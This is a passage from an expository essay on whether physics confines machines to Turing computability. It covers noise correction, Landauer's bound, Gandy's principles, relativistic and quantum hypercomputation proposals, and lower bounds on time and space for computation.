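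| Carry-□ | Find-□, Carry-1 | □ | Write 1, stay |

If the tape holds only a single 1, the net adds 1 to it in four ticks:

| Tick | Pulses that arrive | Neuron that fires | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start button, scanner 1 | Find-1 | 1 |
| 2 | Find-1, scanner □ | Find-□ | 1 |
| 3 | Find-□, scanner 1 | Carry-1 | 0 |
| 4 | Carry-1, scanner □ | Carry-□ | 10 |

The tape now holds 10, which is two in binary. No neuron receives a pulse from Carry-□, so the net reaches its halting state, in which no neuron fires.

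Without its tape, the net has at most 2⁶ = 64 patterns and can't store a number of arbitrary length. McCulloch and Pitts wrote that nets with a tape can compute exactly the numbers that Turing machines can, and that nets without one can compute only some of them. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, points out that they recognised this limit and that they proved no theorem about what their nets could compute. People still often credit them with a proof that neural nets alone match Turing machines.

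The net shows that the control unit of a Turing machine needs only simple parts that count pulses and pass them on after a delay. But its neurons are idealised to keep perfect time and never misfire, so the construction relates one abstract machine to another. Electronic switches behave closely enough to these neurons to run a computer. Svozil thinks it "hardly questionable" that Turing's model fits into physical space and time, at least in principle, because he sees no conceptual difficulty in dividing space into separate cells that follow deterministic rules. He also says that finite resources and equipment errors are problems for anyone who builds a Turing machine.

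### A finite tape

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Turing's original tape as infinite in one direction. No one can make such a tape, but a run that halts uses only a finite number of squares. The head moves at most one square per step, so a run of a thousand steps visits at most 1,001 squares. The adding machine needs only n + 2 squares for a number of n digits. A builder can therefore start with a short tape and add more whenever the head reaches the end. In 2010 the American hobbyist Mike Davey built a working Turing machine that wrote 0s and 1s with a marker pen on a thousand-foot roll of white film.

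A Turing machine with a fixed length of tape is a finite automaton. The adding machine has three states, including the halting state, and three symbols, so on a tape of ten squares it has 3 × 10 × 3¹⁰ = 1,771,470 possible configurations. If a machine of that size ran for more steps than this, it would have to repeat a configuration and would then loop forever. One could therefore solve the halting problem for fixed-tape machines by running each for more steps than it has configurations. This is impractical for a laptop with eight gigabytes of memory, which has about 2 to the power of 64 billion possible memory contents.

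It is less clear whether physics allows a tape that people can always extend. Svozil argues that physical resources are not even potentially unbounded. Licata (2007), in *Effective Physical Processes and Active Information in Quantum Computing*, discusses the usual reasons for thinking Turing's tape is physically reasonable. One is that the Bekenstein limit caps the number of distinguishable quantum states in a region of a given size, so it is reasonable for a square to hold one of only finitely many symbols. Another is that influences take time to travel, so a machine that needs only one square at a time is more realistic than one that needs the whole tape at once. Licata thinks these arguments sound more like a search for plausibility than a real appeal to microphysics.

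The Bekenstein limit also counts against an endless tape. If each region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, a longer tape needs more room, and a civilisation with access to finite space and matter would eventually run out. People can still build a machine that agrees with a Turing machine on every run that fits into its memory. That is enough for any calculation anyone will ever finish, but the theorems about halting apply to the idealised machine with its endless tape.

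### Noise and error correction

Licata, comparing Turing machines with natural computation, stresses that a single misread symbol can ruin a Turing machine's result. Even a small error rate matters in a long run. If each step independently has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a run of a million steps has about a 37% chance of finishing without an error. For ten million steps, the chance is about 1 in 22,000.

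The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts in lectures that he gave in 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. His simplest method is to run three copies of each part and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability

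3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%.

The voting device can also fail. If it does so 1% of the time, the result is wrong about 1.03% of the time, slightly more often than the original parts, which were wrong 1% of the time. Voting helps over many stages, where errors would otherwise accumulate. At the second stage, each copy is wrong about 2% of the time, because either its input or the copy itself can be at fault, and the result of the vote is wrong about 1.1% of the time. The rate then stays at about 1.1% however many stages follow, provided that the three copies get their inputs from separate machinery, so that their errors remain independent.

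Von Neumann brought the error rate below that of a single device by replacing each wire with a bundle of wires and treating the bundle as a 1 if nearly all its wires carried a 1. If the parts are reliable enough, larger bundles can make the whole computation as reliable as desired, though the bundles in his examples contain thousands of wires.

Longer computations require larger bundles, so this does not provide one fixed design that can run indefinitely. Péter Gács found such a design in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* (1986). It uses a single row of cells, each with a small, constant chance of failing to follow the rule at every step. Many researchers had suspected that any such row must eventually lose all information about its starting state.

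Gács grouped the cells into colonies. Each colony acts as a single cell of a second automaton, which makes fewer errors than the first. The cells of the second automaton form colonies that act as the cells of a third, and so on. Every colony continually repairs its cells. In *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (2001), Gács showed that the cells don't need a common clock.

Ilir Çapuni and Gács later applied similar methods to the Turing machine itself. In *A Reliable Turing Machine* (2021), they construct a one-tape universal machine that can carry out computations of any length even if, at every step, it has a small chance of writing the wrong symbol, entering the wrong state or moving the wrong way. The user must first encode the input redundantly, and longer inputs need more redundancy.

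These theorems remove the objection that noise must eventually make every Turing machine fail. They assume that errors are rare and independent, and that there is always more room. Voting would not help if a fire destroyed all the copies at once. Çapuni and Gács also assume that squares keep their symbols while the head is elsewhere, which real magnetic tape does for only a few decades.

### Heat

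Error correction also uses energy. Before a repair, a damaged cell could be in any of several states, and afterwards it is in the correct one, so the repair erases the information about which error occurred. In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases some minimum amount of heat.

Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and an operation resets it to 0 in either case. Entropy measures how many conditions a system might be in. The cell's entropy falls from k ln 2 to zero, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't decrease, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At absolute temperature T, this requires heat of at least

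Q = kT ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, Landauer's bound is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the bound in 2012 with a microscopic glass bead that a laser held in one of two positions. As they slowed the erasure, the average heat released fell towards the bound.

Landauer's bound applies only when an operation merges different configurations into one. Most of the adding machine's steps don't do this, but the last one can. The machine produces 100 whether it is given 11, which is three, or 011, which is three with an unnecessary zero in front. If the last digits of the two inputs occupy the same square, the final configurations are identical, and no one could tell from the result which input the machine received. If the two inputs were equally likely, the machine has erased one bit.

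Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett found a way around this in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973). His machine has extra tapes and works in three stages. If we number the adding machine's rules from 1 to 6 in the order of its table, its run on 1011 goes as follows:

1. The machine adds 1 as usual and records the number of each rule it uses on a second tape. The first tape ends up with 1100 and the second with 2, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5.
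2. It copies 1100 onto a blank third tape.
3. It undoes its steps in reverse order, using the record on the second tape and removing each entry as it goes.

At the end, the first tape holds 1011 again, the second is blank and the third holds 1100. No two configurations of the machine lead to the same next one, so Landauer's bound sets no minimum for the heat it produces. The machine takes about twice as many steps, plus extra time for copying, and this simple version also needs enough spare tape to record the whole run.

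Such a machine still loses some energy to friction or its equivalent, but the loss can be made as small as desired by running the machine slowly enough. Bennett's example was RNA polymerase, an enzyme that copies DNA into RNA one unit at a time. Random molecular collisions push the enzyme both forwards and backwards, but chemical conditions in the cell favour the forward direction. In a 1982 review, Bennett estimated that the enzyme dissipates about 20kT per unit, roughly 29 times Landauer's bound for one bit. If the forward direction were only slightly favoured, the enzyme would dissipate less energy but take longer.

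Bennett's machine avoids erasure by keeping the input, but anyone who wants to reuse that tape must clear it. In *Thermodynamic Costs of Turing Machines* (2020), the physicists Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert compare two idealised physical designs for the same Turing machine, which starts with only an input and finishes with only an output.

Let x be a program, ℓ(x) its length in bits, y its output and K(y) the length of the shortest program that produces y. One design is thermodynamically reversible if its input bits come from tosses of a fair coin, so we can call it the coin-toss design. On program x it gives off heat of roughly

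kT ln 2 × (ℓ(x) − K(y)).

The other, which we can call the low-heat design, gives off roughly

kT ln 2 × K(x|y),

where K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that recovers x from y. Up to a fixed constant, it gives off no more heat on any input than any design whose heat output a Turing machine could calculate.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert prove that a universal machine can produce any output, however complex, with less heat than a fixed constant if it runs the right program. In the coin-toss design this is the shortest program, because its length ℓ(x) equals the output's Kolmogorov complexity K(y). Yet the average heat over random inputs is infinite.

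For example, suppose a program is 1,000 bits long and the shortest program for the same output is 200 bits long. At room temperature, the coin-toss design gives off about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules of heat (800 bits at 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit). If the extra 800 bits are a comment of all zeros, they are easy to reconstruct, so the low-heat design gives off only a small fraction of that. If the comment is 800 random bits, the two designs give off about the same amount. In each case, both designs follow the same rule table from the same input to the same output, so an engineer could not work out from the table alone how much heat the machine will produce.

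## Do the laws of physics confine every machine to what a Turing machine can compute?

People can build machines that match a Turing machine on every run that fits into memory. They might also be able to build a machine that computes something no Turing machine can. Turing's 1936 analysis doesn't exclude this, because it is about what a person can compute with pencil and paper.

Each limit that Turing placed on his clerk comes from human senses and memory. He allowed only finitely many symbols because in an infinite alphabet some would look too alike to tell apart, and he limited the states of mind for the same reason. *Human and Machine Computation* (Szabó 2017) calls it a clear misinterpretation to read this as an analysis of machines. The limits suited Turing's purpose because, as Shagrir points out in *Effective Computation by Humans and Machines*, the *Entscheidungsproblem* was about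 what people could settle by following rules, so an answer from a superhuman machine would have been irrelevant.

A machine need not change one symbol at a time, as the clerk does. The Game of Life, a cellular automaton that the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, has a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, an on cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, an off cell turns on if exactly three are, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Any number of cells can change in the same step.

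### Gandy's four principles

In *Church's Thesis and Principles for Mechanisms* (1980), Robin Gandy set out to extend Turing's analysis of what a human clerk can compute to "discrete deterministic mechanical devices", which work in separate steps and without randomness. Turing had relied on the limits of human senses. Gandy instead made two physical assumptions, that a device's smallest parts have some minimum size and that no influence travels faster than light. From these he arrived at four principles, which *Zuse's thesis, Gandy's thesis, and Penrose's thesis* (Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak, 2018) illustrates with the Game of Life.

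| Principle | What it requires | In the Game of Life |
|---|---|---|
| Form of description | A set of possible states, and a rule that takes each state to the next | A state is a pattern of on and off cells |
| Limitation of hierarchy | Parts may consist of smaller parts, but only down to a fixed number of levels | A list of pairs of cells describes any pattern |
| Unique reassembly | A limited number of kinds of basic part, which fit together in only one way to give the state | Neighbouring pairs are on–on, on–off, off–on or off–off |
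| Local causation | What happens to each part depends only on a neighbourhood of limited size | A cell's next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours |

Gandy proved that a Turing machine can calculate anything that a device satisfying all four principles can. Showing that one Turing machine can do the work of ten is easy, because it can take their steps in turn. Gandy's theorem is harder to prove because it covers devices in which the number of parts that change together has no upper limit and several parts may act on the same region.

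Wilfried Sieg later simplified the principles, and his version needs no separate principle about levels. As Szabó explains, a device in Sieg's version finds every occurrence of finitely many kinds of pattern in its present state, operates on all of them at once, and assembles the next state from the results. Sieg also proves that a Turing machine can imitate every such device, so anything more powerful must violate one of his axioms.

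Gandy proved that any device satisfying his principles computes only Turing-computable functions. He also claimed that every discrete deterministic mechanical device satisfies them, which is an empirical claim that no proof could establish. He excluded analog devices by definition, and he admitted with regret that local causation fails for machines in Newton's physics, where a rigid rod of any length can transmit a push instantly.

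### One table for all of space

Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, give a shorter proof that starts from five premises about the physical world:

- **Space is homogeneous.** Every place allows the same states and obeys the same law.
- **Time is homogeneous.** The law does not change.
- **Information has a limited density.** A region of finite size has only finitely many possible states.
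- **Influence has a limited speed.** There is a time T such that the state of any region after T depends only on the present state of that region and of everything within one unit of distance.
- **Almost everything starts quiet.** At the beginning, all of space outside some finite region is in a resting state, and a region whose surroundings are also at rest stays at rest.

The proof divides space into cubes with sides one unit long. Since each cube is finite and all places are alike, every cube has the same finite set of n possible states.

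Only finitely many cubes are active at the start, and activity spreads by at most one cube in each interval T, so only finitely many are active at any later step. A list of the active cubes, with their positions and states, therefore describes the whole of space. A coding like the one Turing used for his rule tables turns this list into a single whole number.

A cube's state after one interval depends only on its own current state and those of the 26 cubes that touch it at a face, an edge or a corner. If each cube has n possible states, these 27 cubes can be in n²⁷ combinations of states, so a table with n²⁷ rows gives the outcome in every case. With two states per cube, the table has 134,217,728 rows. Because the law is the same everywhere and always, the same table applies to every cube at every step.

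A Turing machine can work out the next state of all space by looking up only the active cubes and the cubes that touch them, because all other cubes stay quiet. Repeating this k times gives the state at time kT, so the function from k to that state is Turing-computable.

The Game of Life works the same way in two dimensions, with nine cells in each neighbourhood and a table of 2⁹ = 512 rows. Suppose only three cells are on, side by side in a row. Each end cell has one neighbour that is on, so it turns off. The middle cell has two, so it stays on. The cells directly above and below the middle have three each, so they turn on. The row has become a column, and the next step turns it back into a row.

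The theorem shows that a table exists, even if nobody knows what is in it. It also gives the state after any chosen number of steps, but not full knowledge of the future. Some patterns in the Game of Life behave as universal Turing machines, so no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary pattern will ever reach a given condition. Copeland and colleagues describe a similar result about materials, proved in 2015 by Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf. No algorithm can determine, from a description of the local interactions in an idealised quantum material, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the energies just above.

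### What happens without each premise

Arrighi and Dowek show that their theorem needs all five premises. For each premise, they describe an imaginary world that satisfies the other four and computes something no Turing machine can. In the following version, we number the Turing machines and let h(i) be 1 if machine i halts on a blank tape and 0 if it runs forever.

| Premise dropped | What could then happen | How to find h(i) |
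|---|---|---|
| Space is homogeneous | Cell number i swaps 0 and 1 if machine i halts, and otherwise does nothing | Put 0 in cell i and look again one step later |
| Time is homogeneous | At step i, every cell swaps 0 and 1 if machine i halts | See whether a cell changes at step i |
| Limited density | One cell can hold any whole number, and turns i into an even number if machine i halts and an odd number if not | Put i in the cell and see whether the result is even |
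| Limited speed | A digit next to a row of i 1s changes in a single step if machine i halts, however long the row is | Set up the row and watch the digit |
| Quiet start | Nothing ever changes, but cell i has contained h(i) from the beginning | Look in cell i |

Each of these worlds is self-consistent and has an uncomputable function in its laws or its starting state. Gandy noted that significantly weakening almost any of his principles makes every function calculable, and the philosopher David Israel took this as a reason to keep them. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computation*, see nothing absurd in that result. They argue that a function is computable only relative to a set of resources, and that we need evidence to find out which resources our world offers. This seems right. The imaginary worlds show that the proof would fail without its premises, but they give no reason to think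 the premises are true.

Critics of the Turing machine tend to miss that Gandy derives computability from assumptions about space and time. Licata, for example, cites Gandy's paper to show that the Turing machine is compatible with physics, then objects that Turing computation leaves out space and time. A Turing machine can match the outputs of a device spread out in space because the device's parts affect only their neighbours, do so at a limited speed and come in a limited number of kinds. If a part could respond instantly to events at any distance, a Turing machine might not be able to match the device.

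This partly answers Licata's complaint that proofs of equivalence cover only the finished work and leave out how the activity was distributed, because Arrighi and Dowek's proof uses the distribution at every step. The guarantee still covers only outputs, so Licata can still object that the Turing machine misrepresents timing and doesn't explain how the device works. But he can't argue that a rich arrangement in space and time is enough by itself to give a system outputs that no Turing machine can compute, because a system can be arbitrarily intricate and still satisfy the five premises.

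### The quantum version

Quantum theory contradicts the premise that a finite region has finitely many states. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, can be in any state

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |α|² + |β|² = 1,

and the numbers α and β vary continuously. Yet a measurement gives only 0 or 1, with probabilities |α|² and |β|².

The general rules of quantum theory do not exclude uncomputable processes either. They require an isolated system to evolve unitarily, which means reversibly and with the total probability staying at 1. In 1997 the physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that these rules allow an operation that takes a number i and a digit b, and flips b if Turing machine i halts. The operation is reversible, since doing it twice restores the original digit, but it would solve the halting problem. The physicist David Deutsch had argued in 1985 that quantum computers compute nothing that Turing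 machines can't. Both were right, because Deutsch's argument applies to quantum Turing machines, which an ordinary Turing machine can simulate (very slowly) by multiplying matrices, while Nielsen's applies to everything the rules allow.

Arrighi and Dowek looked for physical premises that would exclude operations like Nielsen's. They keep the homogeneity of space and time, and change the rest as follows:

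- A measurement on a finite region has only finitely many possible outcomes, though the region may have infinitely many states.
- The numbers α and β come from a restricted system, which consists of the fractions and a few additions such as √2. Otherwise, someone could hide the answers to the halting problem in the digits of α.
- The speed limit applies to what measurements on a region can reveal.
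- The resting state is "pure", meaning that it contains no uncertainty beyond what quantum theory itself requires.
- The evolution of the whole is unitary.

The main difficulty is entanglement. In the classical proof, the states of the separate cubes determine the state of the whole. If two cubes are entangled, complete descriptions of each one leave out how their measurement results are correlated. Arrighi and Dowek therefore rely on an earlier theorem by Arrighi, Vincent Nesme and Reinhard Werner, which shows that any unitary evolution with a speed limit breaks down into small operations, each on a few neighbouring cubes. Since space is homogeneous, the operation is the same everywhere, and one finite matrix replaces the classical table.

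Nielsen's operation doesn't meet these premises, because no cell can hold an arbitrarily large i. If i is spread over many cells, the digit b would have to depend on all of them within one interval.

The requirement of unitary evolution is also necessary. Suppose the laws allowed random changes, and two cells i units apart turned into random digits that were correlated only if machine i halts. Each digit alone would look like a fair coin toss, and nobody could use it to send a signal. But someone who repeated the experiment and compared the pairs would gradually learn whether machine i halts.

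The quantum theorem concerns how the quantum state evolves, so it gives the probabilities of measurement results, not the individual results. Its premises may also be false. Arrighi and Dowek themselves ask whether a limited density of information is compatible with modern physics, since dividing space into cells may conflict with the principle that no direction is special.

### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

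Most proposals for a stronger machine involve a supertask, which is an infinite number of steps completed in a finite time. If a Turing machine takes a minute for its first step, half a minute for the second, a quarter for the third and so on, it completes infinitely many steps within two minutes, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. To solve the halting problem for a given machine, this accelerating machine writes 0 on its first square, simulates the given machine, and changes the 0 to 1 if the simulation halts. After two minutes, the square shows 1 if the given machine halts and 0 if it never does.

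If the tape's squares are a centimetre wide, the head has to move faster than light by its 42nd step. The mathematician Brian Davies avoided this problem in *Building Infinite Machines* (2001) by using a series of ever smaller machines. Each machine is a mechanical computer with a robotic factory. It carries out one step of the simulation and, if the program hasn't halted, builds a smaller and faster copy of itself. The machines shrink so quickly that the whole infinite series takes up little more room than the first one, and signals never exceed a fixed speed. Copeland and Shagrir explain that this doesn't require infinitely strong materials or infinite energy in a finite volume. But it does require matter that can be divided forever without changing its properties, and real matter is made of atoms.

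Licata describes another Newtonian example, in which particles under gravity collide infinitely many times in a finite time, and each collision serves as a step of computation. The particles draw infinite energy from their gravitational attraction, and he accepts that the example is of purely theoretical interest.

General relativity offers a more serious possibility, because time can pass at different rates for different travellers. In a Malament–Hogarth space-time, one traveller can have an endless future that lies entirely within another's past. Suppose an ordinary computer follows the endless path and simulates a Turing machine, sending a signal if the machine halts. An observer on the other path writes 0 and changes it to 1 if a signal arrives. After an hour by the observer's clock, the computer has had infinitely long to run, so the digit shows whether the Turing machine halts. Some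 solutions of Einstein's equations for rotating black holes have this structure, and István Németi and his colleagues have suggested that people might one day build such a computer.

This relativistic computer consists of two digital computers whose signals never outrun light, so it appears to respect both of Gandy's physical assumptions. Copeland and Shagrir argue that it still escapes his theorem because he used "deterministic" in an unusually strict sense. His first principle requires each state to follow from the one just before it. If no signal arrives, the observer's final 0 depends on the computer never having sent one, but the computer has no last step for the 0 to follow. The starting conditions and the laws still fix the result, which physicists would normally call deterministic. Shagrir describes the same gap as Gandy's unstated assumption that a finished computation has finitely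 many steps.

If physics allows it, the relativistic computer therefore counts against Gandy's claim that his principles cover every discrete deterministic device. It doesn't count against his theorem, or against Arrighi and Dowek's theorem, which assumes ordinary flat space and describes a system's state only after a finite number of equal time intervals.

Gandy's principles also exclude some machines that do nothing extraordinary. Shagrir gives the example of a neural network for placing n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that none attacks another. It has one node for each square, and every node responds to all the others at each step. An ordinary board requires 64 nodes and 4,096 connection weights. Each node's neighbourhood grows with the board, so its size has no fixed limit. A Turing machine can easily carry out the network's calculations, but this doesn't follow from Gandy's theorem.

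### Limits on relativistic acceleration

Malament–Hogarth space-times come from general relativity alone. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, ask what happens when quantum effects are included. They define the time advantage α as the computer's running time divided by τ, the time that passes for the observer.

In flat space, the observer can gain time by making a fast round trip while the computer stays behind, since the traveller ages less. A round trip requires acceleration, and quantum theory predicts that an accelerating observer finds empty space warm. This is the Unruh effect, and harder acceleration makes it hotter. For an observer who can survive temperatures up to T, Borsten and Kim derive

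ln α ≤ πTτ,

in units where the speed of light, Planck's constant (divided by 2π) and Boltzmann's constant are all 1. In everyday units, an observer who can tolerate room temperature could gain a factor of up to about e to the power of 10¹⁴ in one second. That would be far more than anyone could use, and the acceleration would be about 10²² times that of gravity on Earth. But it is finite, and no finite advantage solves the halting problem, because some machines run forever.

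Anti-de Sitter space, a curved space-time that physicists often study, is a Malament–Hogarth space-time. In it, the computer can accelerate towards the edge of space and experience infinite time while the observer waits for a finite time. The computer, rather than the observer, then gets warm. Its temperature T stays constant and may be low, but in a warm environment the computer always has a small chance of colliding with a particle of very high energy. Over an infinite time, such a collision is practically certain. A computer that can withstand energies up to E lasts for a time that grows exponentially with E/T, which is very long but finite.

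In the black hole version, the observer falls in while the computer stays outside and sends signals after them. Black holes slowly evaporate, so the computer has only a finite time to run. Surrounding the black hole with radiation at the same temperature could keep it from evaporating, but the radiation would eventually destroy the computer. Borsten and Kim also consider whether a black hole might stop evaporating by itself because it has some charge that it can't lose, but they rely on several conjectures about quantum gravity to exclude this.

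Their case is therefore strongest for flat and anti-de Sitter space, where it uses established physics, and weaker for black holes. They assume throughout that the observer and the computer are physical objects with a fixed limit on the energies they can survive. An observer made purely of information that could travel as a beam of light would escape some of their conclusions.

### Kieu's quantum proposal

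Licata's claim that physical systems can solve undecidable problems relies largely on adiabatic quantum computers. In his 2007 paper on quantum computing, Licata counts these among the systems people can build, but treats relativistic computers as thought experiments. His main example is physicist Tien Kieu's method for Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a general way to determine whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed the proof that no Turing machine can do this for every equation.

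Kieu turns the equation into a physical system whose energy is the square of the polynomial. For x² − 2y² − 1 = 0, a state with x particles of one kind and y of another has energy (x² − 2y² − 1)². When x = 3 and y = 2, the energy is (9 − 8 − 1)² = 0, so the equation has a solution. For 2x − 2y − 1 = 0, the left side is always odd, so the energy is never less than 1 and there is no solution. Someone who could find the lowest energy of any such system could therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem.

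To find it, Kieu starts with a simple system in its lowest-energy state and gradually changes it into the system that represents the equation. According to the adiabatic theorem of quantum mechanics, the system will very probably stay in its lowest-energy state if the change is slow enough. Licata concludes that "the 'algorithm' is the system itself".

How slowly the process must run depends on the gap between the two lowest energies during the change, which nobody knows in advance. Kieu suggested running the process more and more slowly until one result had a probability above one half, and claimed that this result must be the lowest-energy state. Warren Smith refuted the claim in *Three Counterexamples Refuting Kieu's Plan for "Quantum Adiabatic Hypercomputation"* (2006) with examples in which a different state can pass Kieu's test. The examples are small enough to check by direct calculation.

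Amit Hagar and Alexandre Korolev argued in *Quantum Hypercomputability?* (2006) that anyone who believes quantum mechanics should expect Kieu's device to fail. A user who doesn't know the gap can't tell whether the process was slow enough to trust the answer. More generally, if a formula gave a safe running time for every equation, a Turing machine could calculate the evolution for that length of time, find the most probable result and solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which no Turing machine can do. Gandy had raised a similar objection to analog machines in an unpublished manuscript of 1993.

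Copeland and Shagrir report that Kieu, in reply to Gandy, described his method as probabilistic and able to make the chance of a wrong answer as small as desired. But this depends on a reliable way to recognise the lowest-energy state, and Smith's counterexamples showed that Kieu's way is unreliable. Licata therefore cannot use Kieu's proposal as a working example of a physical system that computes something a Turing machine cannot.

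### Could anyone use such a machine?

Even if physics allowed a process with uncomputable results, people might not be able to use it to compute. Gualtiero Piccinini therefore limits the modest physical Church–Turing thesis to processes that someone could use to find the values of a function chosen beforehand.

A relativistic computer would be very hard to use in this way. An observer who has fallen into a black hole can't come back to try another input or report the result to anyone outside. The computer must run forever without breaking down, and it needs unlimited memory because the simulation may require it. The absence of a signal is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the simulated machine runs forever or that a stray particle has destroyed the computer.

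The usability requirement also excludes storing the answers to the halting problem in a real number. A length could in principle have h(1), h(2), h(3) and so on as its binary digits, so that anyone who measured it exactly could read off the answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this would require preparing or measuring the length with unlimited precision, and there is no evidence that anyone can.

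Not everyone accepts such a strict requirement. Copeland and colleagues argue that a relativistic computer, if physically possible, would compute the halting function according to several leading accounts of computation, including the causal and mechanistic ones. They regard the modest and bold physical Church–Turing theses as open empirical questions, though they know of no evidence against the bold thesis. In contrast, Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, find it hard to imagine a buildable device that would violate Gandy's principles.

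The n-queens network shows that this goes too far if we apply the principles literally to each step of an abstract machine. But it fits the evidence as a judgement about computing power, because each proposed device needs something unlimited that nobody has found, such as infinite speed, endlessly divisible matter, a computer that lasts forever or perfect precision.

Usability matters less for Licata's question about organisms. A cell doesn't need to look up the values of a function that somebody chose beforehand, so it could in principle benefit from an uncomputable process that no engineer could use. Such a process would refute the bold thesis but not the modest one. Biologists would find it difficult to recognise, because any finite series of measurements is also consistent with some Turing-computable process.

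## What does the Turing machine leave out about space and time?

Licata's third premise, that Turing computation leaves open how processing unfolds in space and time, is only partly true. The definition of a Turing machine fixes the order of the steps and lets the head move at most one square per step. Anyone with the rule table can therefore count the steps a run takes and the squares it uses.

Ladha and colleagues date the field built on these counts to 1965, when Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns measured a problem's difficulty by the number of steps a Turing machine needs for an input of a given length. A problem belongs to the class P if some Turing machine solves it in "polynomial time", meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Many computer scientists treat membership of P as a rough test of whether a problem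 is practical to solve.

### Checking a palindrome

The number of steps a computation takes depends on how the machine's memory is laid out. Consider checking whether a string is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same both ways, like abba. For a string of n letters, a machine with one tape can record the first letter in its state, erase it from the tape, move to the other end and compare it with the last letter. If the two match, the machine erases the last letter, returns to the start of what remains and repeats. The trips get shorter, but together they take about n²/2 steps, or about 500,000 for 1,000 letters.

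A machine with two tapes, each with its own head, can copy the string onto the second tape and return the first head to the start. It then moves the heads in opposite directions and compares one pair of letters at each step. This takes about 3n steps, or 3,000 for the same string.

No one-tape machine can do much better than n² steps when recognizing palindromes of length n. *Old Ideas and Lower Bounds on SAT* credits the first proof to the computer scientist Fred Hennie. *Time lower bound for palindromes* (2008) explains the basic idea, which is that the letters to compare are far apart and the head can carry only a little information on each trip.

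To make this exact, choose a boundary between two neighbouring squares and write down the machine's state each time the head crosses it. This list is the crossing sequence at that boundary, and nothing else passes from one side to the other. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Consider strings made of a block of m letters, each a or b, then 2m copies of c, then the first block backwards. There are 2ᵐ such strings, and all are palindromes.
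2. Suppose two of these strings have the same crossing sequence somewhere in their middle sections. Cut both strings there, and join the left part of the first to the right part of the second. Each part meets the head in the same states and the same order as before, so the machine accepts the joined string. But the two ends come from different palindromes and don't match, so the machine has made a mistake.
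3. In a correct machine, different strings therefore have different crossing sequences. A machine with q states has at most q to the power of ℓ + 1 crossing sequences of length ℓ or less. To supply all 2ᵐ strings, it needs some long ones. For at least one string, every crossing sequence in the middle has at least m/log₂q − 1 entries.
4. The middle has 2m boundaries, and every crossing takes a step, so the machine needs at least 2m(m/log₂q − 1) steps for that string.

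If the one-tape machine has 16 states and m is 1,000, the string has 4,000 letters and the machine needs at least 2,000 × 249 = 498,000 steps. A two-tape machine needs about 12,000. Katz (2007), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, points out that this result shows a difference in power between one-tape and two-tape machines, although both compute the same functions. The gap is limited, since extra tapes never bring a problem into P that was outside it.

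### Squares without size

A Turing machine defines which squares are next to each other and the order of its steps, but not how wide a square is or how long a step takes. In their 2003 paper *Space, Time and Cognition*, the physicist Bailly and the mathematician Longo trace this to the machine's origin in formal logic rather than physics. They argue that its abstract description doesn't depend on any spatial structure, and that its physical dimensions don't affect what it can express. Its clock only records one discrete state after another in a single absolute time. Physicists, in contrast, can't analyse anything without considering space, time and the number of their dimensions.

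Turing left out geometry on purpose. He notes that children sometimes use the two-dimensional layout of the page when they do arithmetic, but he decides that this layout is "no essential of computation" and replaces the page with a tape (quoted in Vitanyi, *Non-Sequential Computation and Laws of Nature*, 1986).

The number of dimensions doesn't change which functions a machine can compute, but it does affect how long the work takes. Suppose many small processors multiply two n-by-n matrices, and each number takes up one unit of room. The n² numbers in one matrix fill a square n units wide, but they fit into a cube about n^(2/3) units wide. For a million numbers, the widths are 1,000 and 100, so signals travel about a tenth as far in the cube. *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space* (2024) describes methods for matrices and mazes that help in three dimensions but not in two.

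Computer scientists could ignore physical time for decades because most computers did one thing at a time. Vitanyi explains that if each basic operation takes between X and 4X seconds, n operations take between nX and 4nX seconds. Anyone who measures X can therefore get a fair estimate of the running time from the number of steps. This no longer works when many processors cooperate, because they have to wait for one another's messages.

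### How much the speed of light allows

Vitanyi's main example comes from a textbook on chip design by Carver Mead and Lynn Conway. They imagined a tree of processors for problems such as finding a short route through many cities. The first processor sends the problem to two others, each of those sends it to two more, and so on for n rounds. Each of the roughly 2ⁿ processors in the last round tries one route, and the answers travel back up the tree. If every message takes the same time, the search takes time proportional to n.

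But 2ⁿ processors need room. If each has a volume of one unit, they can't all fit into a sphere of radius less than

R = (3 × 2ⁿ / 4π)^(1/3).

The radius doubles whenever n grows by 3. For processors one micrometre wide, it grows as follows:

| Rounds (n) | Processors (2ⁿ) | Smallest radius | Time for light to travel from centre to edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 6.7 kilometres | 22 microseconds |
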